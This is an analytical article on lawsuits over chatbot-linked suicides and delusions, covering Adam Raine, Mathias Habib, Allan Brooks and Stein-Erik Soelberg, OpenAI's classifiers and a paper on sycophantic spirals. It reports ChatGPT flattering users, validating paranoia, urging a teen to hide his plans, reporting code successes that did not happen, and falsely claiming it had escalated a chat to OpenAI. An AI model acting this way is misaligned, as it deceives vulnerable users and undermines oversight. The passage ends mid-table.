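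The families had every right to settle, and they might have lost at trial. Because they settled, no jury heard medical experts argue about what caused Setzer's death, and no judge made a final ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech. A trial might also have revealed what Character.AI knew about users like him, including whether its systems ever flagged his conversations, whether an employee looked at them, and how many other teenagers were writing similar things. Engineers would need that information to work out what went wrong and whether the later changes would have helped.

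In September 2025 Garcia told the senators that her lawyers had reviewed further messages her son sent just before he died, but that she had not been allowed to read them because the company claimed they were confidential trade secrets.

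## Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Unlike Character.AI, whose main product is companionship, ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool, and Adam Raine started using it for schoolwork. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, 137 days after he died. Most of the public information about his conversations comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed later that year. The lawyers chose which chats to quote, and OpenAI disputes the picture those excerpts give.

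### From homework to confidant

In September 2024 Adam asked ChatGPT about geometry, chemical formulas, Spanish verbs and the Hundred Years' War. In October he used it to study California's driving rules. By November he was also talking to it about music, jiu-jitsu and Japanese comics.

Late that autumn, he began telling ChatGPT about his feelings, saying that he was lonely and anxious and that he had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. According to the complaint, ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings more, but did not suggest seeing a professional. Taken one at a time, these replies are not obviously bad, and a kind friend might have said much the same.

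In December, Raine wrote to ChatGPT that when his anxiety was bad, it calmed him to know that he could take his own life. ChatGPT answered that he was not alone and that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". The complaint alleges that from January ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, sometimes with crisis resources attached. In March he told it about several suicide attempts and said that nobody else knew of them.

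The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling anyone. After he described a difficult talk with his mother on 27 March, it said it would be "wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep the evidence hidden and described itself as "the first place where someone actually sees you". On 10 April, the day before he died, it offered to help him write a letter to his parents.

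His family saw little of this. Raine told the senators that Adam had been extremely optimistic about his plans until his final weeks and had recently been considering a career in medicine.

### 377 flagged messages

OpenAI runs a moderation classifier, a program that scores messages for content such as self-harm. The complaint gives these figures for Adam's account:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
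| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages scoring above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages scoring above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | more than 20 |

Over roughly the same period, his time on ChatGPT rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours in March.

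According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems recorded all this in real time. The complaint also cites the company's Moderation API, which outside developers can use, so the family's lawyers may have produced some of the scores after Adam's death. If so, those scores show what OpenAI could have detected but don't prove that it did.

A classifier of this kind gives a score to one message or image at a time. Another part of the system decides what to do with the score, usually by comparing it with a threshold. If the threshold were 90%, 23 of Adam's messages would have crossed it and the other 354 would have had no effect. Even a message that crosses the threshold may lead only to a blocked reply or a helpline number. The system then handles the next message without regard to earlier scores, unless someone has built a part that keeps count.

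Counting a user's flagged messages can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. If a classifier flagged 20 messages in one week, each with a 60% chance of being a real sign of danger, and its errors were independent, the chance that all 20 were false alarms would be 0.4^20, or about one in 90 million. In practice the errors are not independent, since a student writing a novel about suicide could set off 20 false alarms for the same reason. But 20 flags in a week would still justify a closer look, even though no single message would.

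According to the complaint, the last image Adam sent, a photograph of his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk. Anyone who had read the previous month's messages would have seen it very differently.

The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI had the means to analyse whole conversations, end them or send them to a human reviewer. They point out that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics. The comparison is only partly fair. A program can recognise a request for lyrics from one message, and a mistaken refusal does the user little harm. A mistaken alarm about suicide could lead to a stranger reading someone's private thoughts or the police coming to their door. With ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, a system that wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each week would flag 50,000 people.

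OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that human reviewers look at conversations in which users plan to harm others, and that it may refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy is defensible, but there are many possible steps between calling the police and carrying on with the conversation. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline".

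### Why long conversations are harder to make safe

OpenAI published that post on the day the Raines sued. The company wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so sooner. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

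The company said it had learned this "over time" but didn't say when. So some people at OpenAI knew of the weakness before the public heard about it on the day the lawsuit was filed. The post also admitted that the system had sometimes failed to block content because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

OpenAI did not explain why safety training weakens in long conversations, but the growing context may be the reason. In a new chat, a message about suicide has little text before it and resembles the examples on which the developer trained the model to respond with care. After weeks of intimate talk, the context may hold hundreds of exchanges in which ChatGPT has played the one friend who understands. Because the model writes likely continuations, it will tend to stay in that role. Developers probably also have fewer long conversations to train on, because such conversations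 are expensive to produce and judge.

OpenAI said it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone mentions suicide in one chat and later opens another. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) noted that ChatGPT can refer to earlier conversations, which makes consistent protection harder.

A test that sends one message and grades one reply starts with an empty context, so it cannot find a weakness that appears only after many messages. A multi-turn evaluation tests the chatbot over a long conversation instead. The complaint compares two results for GPT-4o from the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to requests for self-harm instructions 100% of the time in single-message tests, but only 73.5% of the time in tests with several rounds of dialogue.

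Some of that fall may have come from harder questions rather than length. But it is a large difference for a model that had seemed perfect, and it appeared in a report on the model's successor about four months after Adam died.

Longer use makes a dangerous reply more likely even if a chatbot's safeguards don't weaken. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one sensitive message in 1,000, at random. A test with 100 such messages would produce no dangerous replies about 90% of the time. A user who sent 1,000 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, according to the complaint, though not all were about suicide.

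Multi-turn evaluation is clearly better than testing single replies, but a few rounds of dialogue are very different from seven months of use. In a later update on its mental health work, OpenAI said it was using new evaluations that simulate extended conversations on the subject. Simulated users are useful if they behave like real ones, but a tester may not think to simulate a boy who starts with chemistry homework and first mentions suicide three months later.

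### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In the filing, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that he had told ChatGPT about risk factors going back several years before he first used it, including recurring suicidal thoughts, and that he had repeatedly asked people in his life for help and felt they had ignored him.

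OpenAI also argued that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, TechSpot reported. OpenAI's terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm and warn against relying on ChatGPT as the only source of truth. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the complaint had quoted selectively from chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, it said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

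Adam's father's account supports OpenAI's claim about warnings. He repeatedly saw helpline messages in the chats, especially when Adam had asked for specific information, Oman Observer reported. The number of warnings is less certain. The Washington Post analysed account data from the family's lawyers and counted 74 warnings against suicide, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. This may not conflict with OpenAI's count, because OpenAI also includes suggestions to contact a trusted person.

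By either count, ChatGPT warned Raine many times. But it's hard to know how much a warning helped when, a few messages later, ChatGPT told the teenager not to confide in his mother. As with the replies from Setzer's Daenerys character, the number of good replies doesn't show the effect of the conversation as a whole.

The claim about earlier risk is also plausible, and the complaint itself quotes Adam saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT gave him the idea, but months of conversation could still have made his condition worse or kept him from getting help. To settle that, a court would need to consider what would probably have happened to him without ChatGPT, which can't be determined from the transcripts alone.

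OpenAI's argument about misuse is weaker as a claim about engineering, whatever its legal merits. OpenAI said in its August post that it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to people who say they want to hurt themselves, so it had foreseen this kind of use. Iterative deployment also depends on learning from what people actually do with a product, including what the terms forbid.

### The family's reply and the changed rules

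Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He told the press that OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else and was even blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

He was referring to OpenAI's written rules for the model. The complaint describes three versions. Guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests with a reply such as "I can't answer that", and inappropriate content included anything that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the Model Spec. In conversations about mental health, the new rules required ChatGPT to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation".

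OpenAI's 12 February 2025 revision of the Model Spec left suicide and self-harm out of its list of disallowed content and put them in a section about taking extra care in risky situations. It still said that ChatGPT must not encourage or enable self-harm. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI relaxed the rules to keep people talking, and that the resulting instructions were impossible to follow because they required ChatGPT to stay in the conversation without reinforcing the user's thoughts. They say that after February Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300 and that his messages about self-harm increased tenfold.

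The documents are evidence of what OpenAI intended, but the complaint probably overstates what the first one required. A rule against content that promotes or depicts self-harm does not obviously require ChatGPT to refuse when a user says he feels hopeless. OpenAI's account also differs from the complaint's, since it says it had been training its models to respond with empathy since early 2023, well before the first Model Spec. The timing proves little by itself, because Adam was already becoming more attached to ChatGPT before February, and OpenAI also updated the model itself on 29 January and 27 March.

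A flat refusal might not have been safer either. Someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may take "I can't answer that" as another rejection. In a September 2025 open letter that the complaint cites, a group of clinicians suggested something in between. They wanted ChatGPT to reply immediately that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, and to direct the person to someone they trust or to the 988 crisis line.

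The rule about never quitting a conversation seems harder to defend. Staying with a distressed person is sensible for ten minutes, but if the conversation goes on for four hours a day, it could help isolate that person from everyone else.

The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, reject OpenAI's admission about long conversations, although it might seem to help their case. They call it a distraction from the changed rules and say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, even in a first exchange. If so, testing single replies could have found part of the problem, provided the testers checked for missing warnings as well as forbidden instructions.

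### What OpenAI has changed since

The first improvement OpenAI pointed to was GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. The company said GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published at the start of September, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. It also planned to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

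By November, parents could limit how their children used ChatGPT and receive alerts if the system detected signs that a teenager might be in distress, Claims Journal reported. But the amended complaint says that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. It also says that a Washington Post reporter got around the controls within minutes.

That test measures whether a determined user can escape the controls, not whether the alerts reach parents in time when the controls are on. The bigger limit is that parents have to find the feature and set it up, and the Raines did not know their son was in danger, let alone from the program he used for homework.

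Checking ages could help with teenagers who pretend to be adults. Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI would "roll out age-gating more fully" that December, limiting what users could do based on their age. Age checks would not have helped much in Adam's case if, as the complaint says, ChatGPT had already stored his age.

OpenAI has also published test scores for a later update to GPT-5. The share of acceptable replies in its suicide tests rose from 77% to 91%, The Decoder reported, and the company said the model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. Outside experts reviewed over 1,800 replies. If these figures are accurate, OpenAI has made progress on the weakness it admitted in August. But OpenAI designed the tests, and nine in every 100 replies to the difficult cases were still unacceptable.

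On 14 May 2026, 13 months after Adam's death, OpenAI announced an update aimed at harm that builds up slowly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that ChatGPT can now better recognise danger that emerges over time through "subtle or evolving cues". The system writes safety summaries, which apparently carry earlier warning signs forward. These summaries seem to provide the running record of warning signs that was missing before.

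OpenAI reported a 39% improvement in suicide and self-harm cases on a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting point. If it means that the share of safe replies rose by 39%, the earlier share was at most 72%, since a higher one would have risen past 100%. That would be much lower than the scores for the earlier GPT-5 update. The new tests may have been harder, which would suggest that the earlier ones missed many problems.

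There is less independent evidence. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, found that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all needed "further refinement" in how they answered questions about suicide, according to Fortune (2025). They published the study on the day the Raines sued, before any of these fixes except GPT-5, so it can serve only as a baseline for the later ones. OpenAI has since added Trusted Contact, which it says notifies someone the user has chosen when the user may need support. Like parental controls, it depends on someone setting it up before a crisis.

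### Mathias Habib and the later models

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents, Charbel Habib and Soha Samaha, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives their account. For nearly three years he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, to ask about homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, a classic of Stoic philosophy. He first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, because he wanted to be sure he wasn't getting involved in something harmful.

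The family alleges that over the next three months ChatGPT led him from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism, and encouraged dark ideas about life and death. At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. According to Khaberni's *عائلة لبنانية تقاضي OPEN AI*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT described this as freedom and did not end the conversation or alert anyone. The complaint also says the platform had stored his age. He died 23 days after that conversation.

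Mathias's father told Al Arabiya, in remarks that Khaberni reported, that the family began to suspect ChatGPT because of an Instagram post that appeared after Mathias died, which they allege ChatGPT had helped him schedule. According to the family, a police investigation found no history of mental illness or family conflict and named the philosophical discussions as a contributing factor. No court has tested these claims, and families do not always know about a teenager's earlier distress, as the Raines had not known about Adam's.

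If the account is accurate, Mathias would have been harder to detect than Adam. Mathias's parents describe no pattern of excessive use, so a reminder to take a break might never have appeared. A conversation about whether life has meaning can be what a curious 15-year-old needs, and a classifier would rate most of its sentences harmless. But any system that scores single messages should have recognised the question of 30 March, and by then OpenAI had spent months improving its responses to such questions.

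It therefore matters a good deal which model answered Mathias. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations representing the family, does not name the model in its announcement. It says the lawyers expect the case to join a coordinated California proceeding over the design and release of GPT-4o, but this does not establish which model he used.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the month before the exchange of 30 March, so at least that exchange almost certainly involved a later model. If the transcripts confirm both the model and the reply that the family alleges, the improvements of 2025 had not removed the problem, though we cannot tell from a single case whether they made it rarer.

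OpenAI has sometimes answered such lawsuits by pointing out that the model has changed. When Kristie Carrier sued over the death of her daughter Alice, a company spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking and said the conversations had taken place on an older version that was no longer available (Hamit, 2026, *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*). OpenAI may eventually be able to say the same about the version Mathias used. Twenty-two days after he died, it announced the update meant to recognise danger that builds up over time.

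## Allan Brooks, Stein-Erik Soelberg and beliefs reinforced over weeks

Most of Allan Brooks's messages were about mathematics, so OpenAI's moderation classifier would have found little to flag in them, though there was plenty to flag in Adam Raine's. Brooks went through a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot strengthen a false belief turn by turn. The press often calls the result AI psychosis, which is not a diagnosis.

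### From pi to the National Security Agency

Brooks was 47, divorced, and raising three sons in Cobourg, Ontario. He had used ChatGPT for emails and work since 2023, and for nearly two years it was just a useful tool, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf. He also asked it for recipes and vented to it about his divorce. "I always felt like it was right," he told the New York Times, as reported by DT Next.

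On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi after watching a video about it with his eight-year-old. When he remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript for the Times, thought ChatGPT's tone began to change from accurate to flattering at that point. Within 36 messages, ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil", according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a magazine article that draws heavily on Brooks's own account.

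Around midnight, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he had never finished high school, it cited Leonardo da Vinci as someone who had also lacked formal education.

By 8 May ChatGPT was telling Brooks that their theory, which it named chronoarithmics, was worth patenting. It then proposed applying the theory to cryptography, and Brooks upgraded to a paid subscription to continue. At first ChatGPT wrote real programs to break the codes, but when the programs made little progress, it reported successes that had not happened. Terence Tao, the UCLA mathematician, told the Times that language models often "cheat like crazy" when someone asks them for code to verify a claim. Brooks had no training in computer science and couldn't tell that the reported successes were false.

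The supposed success made Brooks's hobby seem urgent, because if he could break standard encryption, banks and governments were in danger and somebody had to warn them. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other institutions, enclosing documents that ChatGPT had prepared. A mathematician at a US federal agency asked for proof, but nobody else replied. ChatGPT told Brooks that the silence was a sign of how serious the findings were. Hardly anything could then count against the theory, since even silence seemed to confirm it. On 17 May ChatGPT told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him, and he started checking through his curtains before he went outside.

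ChatGPT's claims kept growing. It suggested that Brooks could talk to animals and build a levitation machine. On 18 May he asked whether it was self-aware, and it replied that it was "us aware". A few days later it claimed to have decoded a signal from deep space, so he contacted astronomers too.

Brooks typed about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT produced more than a million, or at least 11 for each of his. The Times counted over 5,000 exchanges and 300 hours in 21 days. That is more than 14 hours a day for a man with a job and children, so the total may include time when he was doing something else. Milton reports more than ten hours a day over 19 days, from 6 to 24 May.

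Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford who read the conversation, said the transcript was "never that disturbing" but that the psychological harm was clear.

### More than 50 reality checks

Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether all this was real, and each time it reassured him. On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only inside their conversation. That described the situation well, but ChatGPT told him that it was not role-playing and that he was "deep in the woods of something real".

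Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever has happened in the scene. By mid-May the context was full of talk of breakthroughs and danger, and a sober answer would have contradicted that story. This also means that the 50 checks were not independent. If each had had an independent 10% chance of an honest answer, the chance of getting none would have been 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. More likely, the same context kept producing the same answer.

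Unlike the parents of Setzer and Raine, people close to Brooks knew what he was discussing with the chatbot. His best friend, Louis, thought he might be onto something and got caught up in it too. His brother was alarmed and told him he seemed manic, but by then Brooks trusted ChatGPT more than his brother. When he reported the comment to ChatGPT, it replied with a long message that included a section arguing that he was not having delusions of grandeur.

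Google's chatbot Gemini helped end the delusion the second time Brooks asked it about the theory. Milton reports that Gemini had first told Brooks he would be a modern Einstein if the theory held up. On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked more neutrally how likely the theory was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance of such a discovery at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks then relayed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour until ChatGPT conceded that it had all been false.

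The Times attributes Gemini's success to receiving the whole story at once instead of piece by piece. That is probably right, but the earlier exchange suggests the wording also mattered. Brooks had to ask without inviting praise, which is hard for someone who badly wants the answer to be yes.

Altman had said that when conversations go down this sort of rabbit hole, "we try to cut them off" or suggest that the user think about something differently. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw no sign of either. ChatGPT recommended professional help and a suicide hotline only after Brooks had seen through the illusion and written that his mental health was 2,000 times worse. WAER (2026) reported that he later said he had been having suicidal thoughts.

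Clinicians disagree about what happened to Brooks. Vasan saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought it significant that he was using cannabis, which can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan worked from a transcript and the therapist met him weeks after the conversation ended, so neither saw him at his worst.

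### What Steven Adler found

Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, read the entire transcript with Brooks's permission and published an analysis in October 2025. He also ran classifiers on part of the transcript. OpenAI had developed these programs in research with MIT and released them publicly earlier that year, according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. The classifiers detect traits in the chatbot's own replies, such as agreeing without reservation, so they can flag a problem even if the user never mentions self-harm.

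Adler applied them to one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that they flagged 86% of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement and 91% for telling Brooks that he was special.

Those figures are striking, but they come from a single conversation already known to have gone badly. Agreement is often correct, and a chatbot helping someone with a recipe may agree with nearly everything the person writes. Before using such a score as an alarm, a company would need to know how often harmless conversations score as high. The second figure is harder to explain away, because helping with a recipe rarely requires telling the person they are unique.

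OpenAI had the tools and the conversations it needed to make that comparison. Adler argued that its classifiers could have detected the over-validation but that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". He had left the company by then and was inferring this from outside. Landymore acknowledges that OpenAI may have been using the classifiers without saying so. But an excerpt from Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation, reprinted in reallyducksoup's *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), supports Adler. They report that OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence, and was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

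The company had an earlier warning. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails, none of them complaints, from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

Brooks first tried to complain through the chatbot. When he demanded that it report itself, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and later that staff would review it as "a high-severity incident". Both statements were false. ChatGPT cannot send a conversation to a human reviewer, and it cannot detect whether an automatic system has flagged one. Its answers were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added the ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, according to Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a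 million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*.

This was worse than an ordinary factual error because a user who believes the company is already investigating has less reason to write to it, so the report may never reach anyone. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks was sceptical enough to contact customer support as well. He described severe psychological harm, offered the full transcripts and warned that others might not get out in time. After an automated screening message, support explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and manage what it remembered. He wrote back that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for the safety or legal team. In its next reply, support discussed factual errors in general and encouraged him to give bad answers a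 thumbs-down, the kind of rating that OpenAI had partly blamed for the flattery in April.

Eventually a support worker at OpenAI recognised the problem. The worker wrote that the case went beyond ordinary errors and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards", DT Next reports. None of these accounts covers what OpenAI then did with Brooks's report.

OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had talked to an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions. Adler does not think the problem is impossible to solve, and he suggests better-staffed support, proper use of the safety tools, and nudges that move users from long chats into new ones. These are fairly ordinary engineering and management measures, so his criticism is compatible with a modest version of the routine-engineering claim.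 He objects that OpenAI already had much of what it needed and had not connected it.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, had worked at Netscape, Yahoo and EarthLink but had been unemployed since 2021. He lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. On 5 August 2025 police found them both dead at home. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide, according to Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man’s Delusions*.

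The fullest account of Soelberg's case is The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025). Its reporters analysed nearly 23 hours of video he had posted, much of it showing him scrolling through his chats, and read 72 pages of police reports. They did not have his complete chat log.

Soelberg first mentioned AI on Instagram in October 2024, when he compared several chatbots. His chats became increasingly delusional in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering April update. He asked ChatGPT for help finding signs that someone had tapped his phone, and it told him he was right to feel watched. He called the chatbot Bobby and came to believe that it had a soul. He appears to have used ChatGPT's memory feature, which would have carried the Bobby persona and his belief in a conspiracy from one chat into the next.

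ChatGPT claimed that a Chinese food receipt contained symbols representing Soelberg's mother and a demon. After she got angry with him for switching off their shared printer, it said her reaction fit someone "protecting a surveillance asset". When he wrote that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents, it said it believed him.

Like Brooks, Soelberg sought a second opinion from the chatbot he was already talking to. He asked ChatGPT for a clinical assessment because he wanted an objective view, and it put his risk of delusion at "near zero".

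OpenAI said that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. The Journal found that it had suggested contacting emergency services when he claimed he had been poisoned. A call might have led him to a doctor who recognised his condition, but the advice treated the poisoning as real. A company that counted referrals to outside help could still record it as a success.

### What his earlier illness does to the claim of causation

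Soelberg had been unwell for years. Police reports going back to late 2018, the year of his divorce, describe alcoholism, suicide attempts and threats to harm himself or others. In 2019 his former wife sought a restraining order. The police arrested him for drunk driving in February 2025, and in March someone reported him for screaming in public.

Soelberg was already ill before he used ChatGPT, and he might have become violent without it. His mother had told friends that she wanted him to move out, so there was also conflict at home that could have arisen without a chatbot. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who reviewed Soelberg's social media accounts for the Journal, said their content was typical of psychosis.

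Soelberg's earlier illness doesn't rule out a contribution from the chatbot. Sakata had treated 12 patients in the past year who were hospitalized for mental health emergencies involving AI. He said that psychosis "thrives when reality stops pushing back", and that chatbots generally do not push back. If he is right, Soelberg's history made him more vulnerable to an agreeable chatbot than Brooks was. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that August, so it was bound to reach many people with serious mental illness.

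The estate of Soelberg's mother sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 11 December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoia and helped to direct it at her, Fortune (2025) reported. His own estate sued OpenAI on 29 December. Its lawyers, Hagens Berman, say in the press release *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts* that ChatGPT first confirmed his suspicions and later began supplying new ones. The title gives the wrong state, as the deaths occurred in Greenwich, Connecticut.

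The complete log could help test both allegations, because it would show who first described Adams as an enemy. The published excerpts are mixed, with Soelberg bringing up the blinking printer and the poisoning, and ChatGPT introducing the surveillance asset and the symbols on the receipt. The complete log would not settle causation, any more than Adam Raine's transcripts do, but it would matter a good deal if it showed that Soelberg had never suspected his mother until ChatGPT suggested it.

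His beliefs before he used ChatGPT are also unclear. In December 2024 he told a childhood friend that he had a connection to the divine, and ended the friendship when the friend would not accept it. This was months before the worst chats but two months after he first posted about chatbots.

### Two different kinds of evidence

| | Brooks | Soelberg |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier mental illness | None reported | Long history, with police reports from 2018 |
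| Duration | About three weeks | Several months |
| Available record | Full export of his chats | Videos he chose to post, and police reports |
| Outcome | He recovered, and sued OpenAI | He killed his mother and himself |

Brooks's case is the better evidence that a chatbot can help to create a delusion. Reporters could trace the belief from its first sentence, and it collapsed within about an hour of his getting a contrary answer he trusted. However, his cannabis use may have contributed, and he may have had psychiatric risks he didn't know about. Soelberg's case involved far greater harm but is weaker evidence. A man trying to document his "awakening" would naturally post the replies that confirmed it, so his videos may leave out times when ChatGPT disagreed.

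Other cases fall between those of Brooks and Soelberg. Brooks now helps run the Human Line, a support and advocacy group that had more than 200 people in its community by January 2026. One member, Tom Millar, had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder before ChatGPT praised his theory of the Big Bang. Another, Joe Alary, spent over $25,000 on equipment during five months of work on an AI companion. Milton reports that Alary refused mood stabilisers after the chatbot supported his doubts about them. Both men spent time in psychiatric wards and later realised that their theories were worthless.

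Brooks's story became public because he posted about it on Reddit, where the Times found him, and then gave the paper his full chat history. If he had been too ashamed to post, the main record outside his own account might have been a support ticket, and the public would not have learned about the 50 reality checks or ChatGPT's false claim to have reported itself.

Soelberg's videos drew attention to his chats with ChatGPT. Without them, the deaths would still have made the local news, but his police record would have seemed enough to explain them, and few people would have asked about a chatbot. Much of the chat record stayed private even after the videos drew attention to it. Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI refused to produce the complete logs, citing confidentiality. Lawyers for Soelberg's estate were still seeking the transcripts from his last days, according to Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s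 estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*. A federal judge has since let the Soelberg estate's suit continue alongside the state case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

The publicity about Brooks also reached someone who was still in the middle of a delusion. WAER interviewed a man called James who had believed he had to rescue his chatbot. He recognised himself a few paragraphs into the Times article.

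## Research on how chatbots reinforce delusions

Allan Brooks kept asking ChatGPT whether his theory was real, so careless thinking alone can hardly explain his delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether even a perfect reasoner could become deluded in the same way. It uses a mathematical model of a user and a chatbot to simulate many thousands of conversations, without real people or chatbots.

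### A perfect reasoner and a flattering chatbot

The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, someone who changes her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants under the rules of probability. In the paper's example, she wonders whether vaccines are dangerous or safe. They are safe, but at first she gives each possibility a 50% chance.

Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% convinced that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds.
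2. The chatbot draws two facts that bear on the question, such as two of the day's headlines.
3. It reports one of them, truthfully or not.
4. The user updates her belief.

The chatbot is sycophantic in a certain share of rounds, which Chandra and colleagues call π. In these rounds it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. In the other rounds it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. The program has no built-in bias towards either answer about vaccines.

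In this model, a delusional spiral is a rise in the user's belief in the false answer over the conversation. It counts as catastrophic if she becomes at least 99% sure of that answer within 100 rounds.

She updates her belief with this formula, in which H is one of the two answers and ∝ means "in proportion to":

new belief in H ∝ P(reply | facts) × P(facts | H) × old belief in H

The first term is her assumption about how the chatbot chooses what to report. She assumes at first that it chooses fairly, which makes the term the same for both answers. It therefore drops out, leaving only the term for the facts. In the simulations, a headline points towards danger 60% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 40% of the time if they are safe, so each reply that points towards danger multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

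Suppose she keeps voicing the worry and the chatbot keeps confirming it:

| Confirming replies so far | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Her belief that they are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
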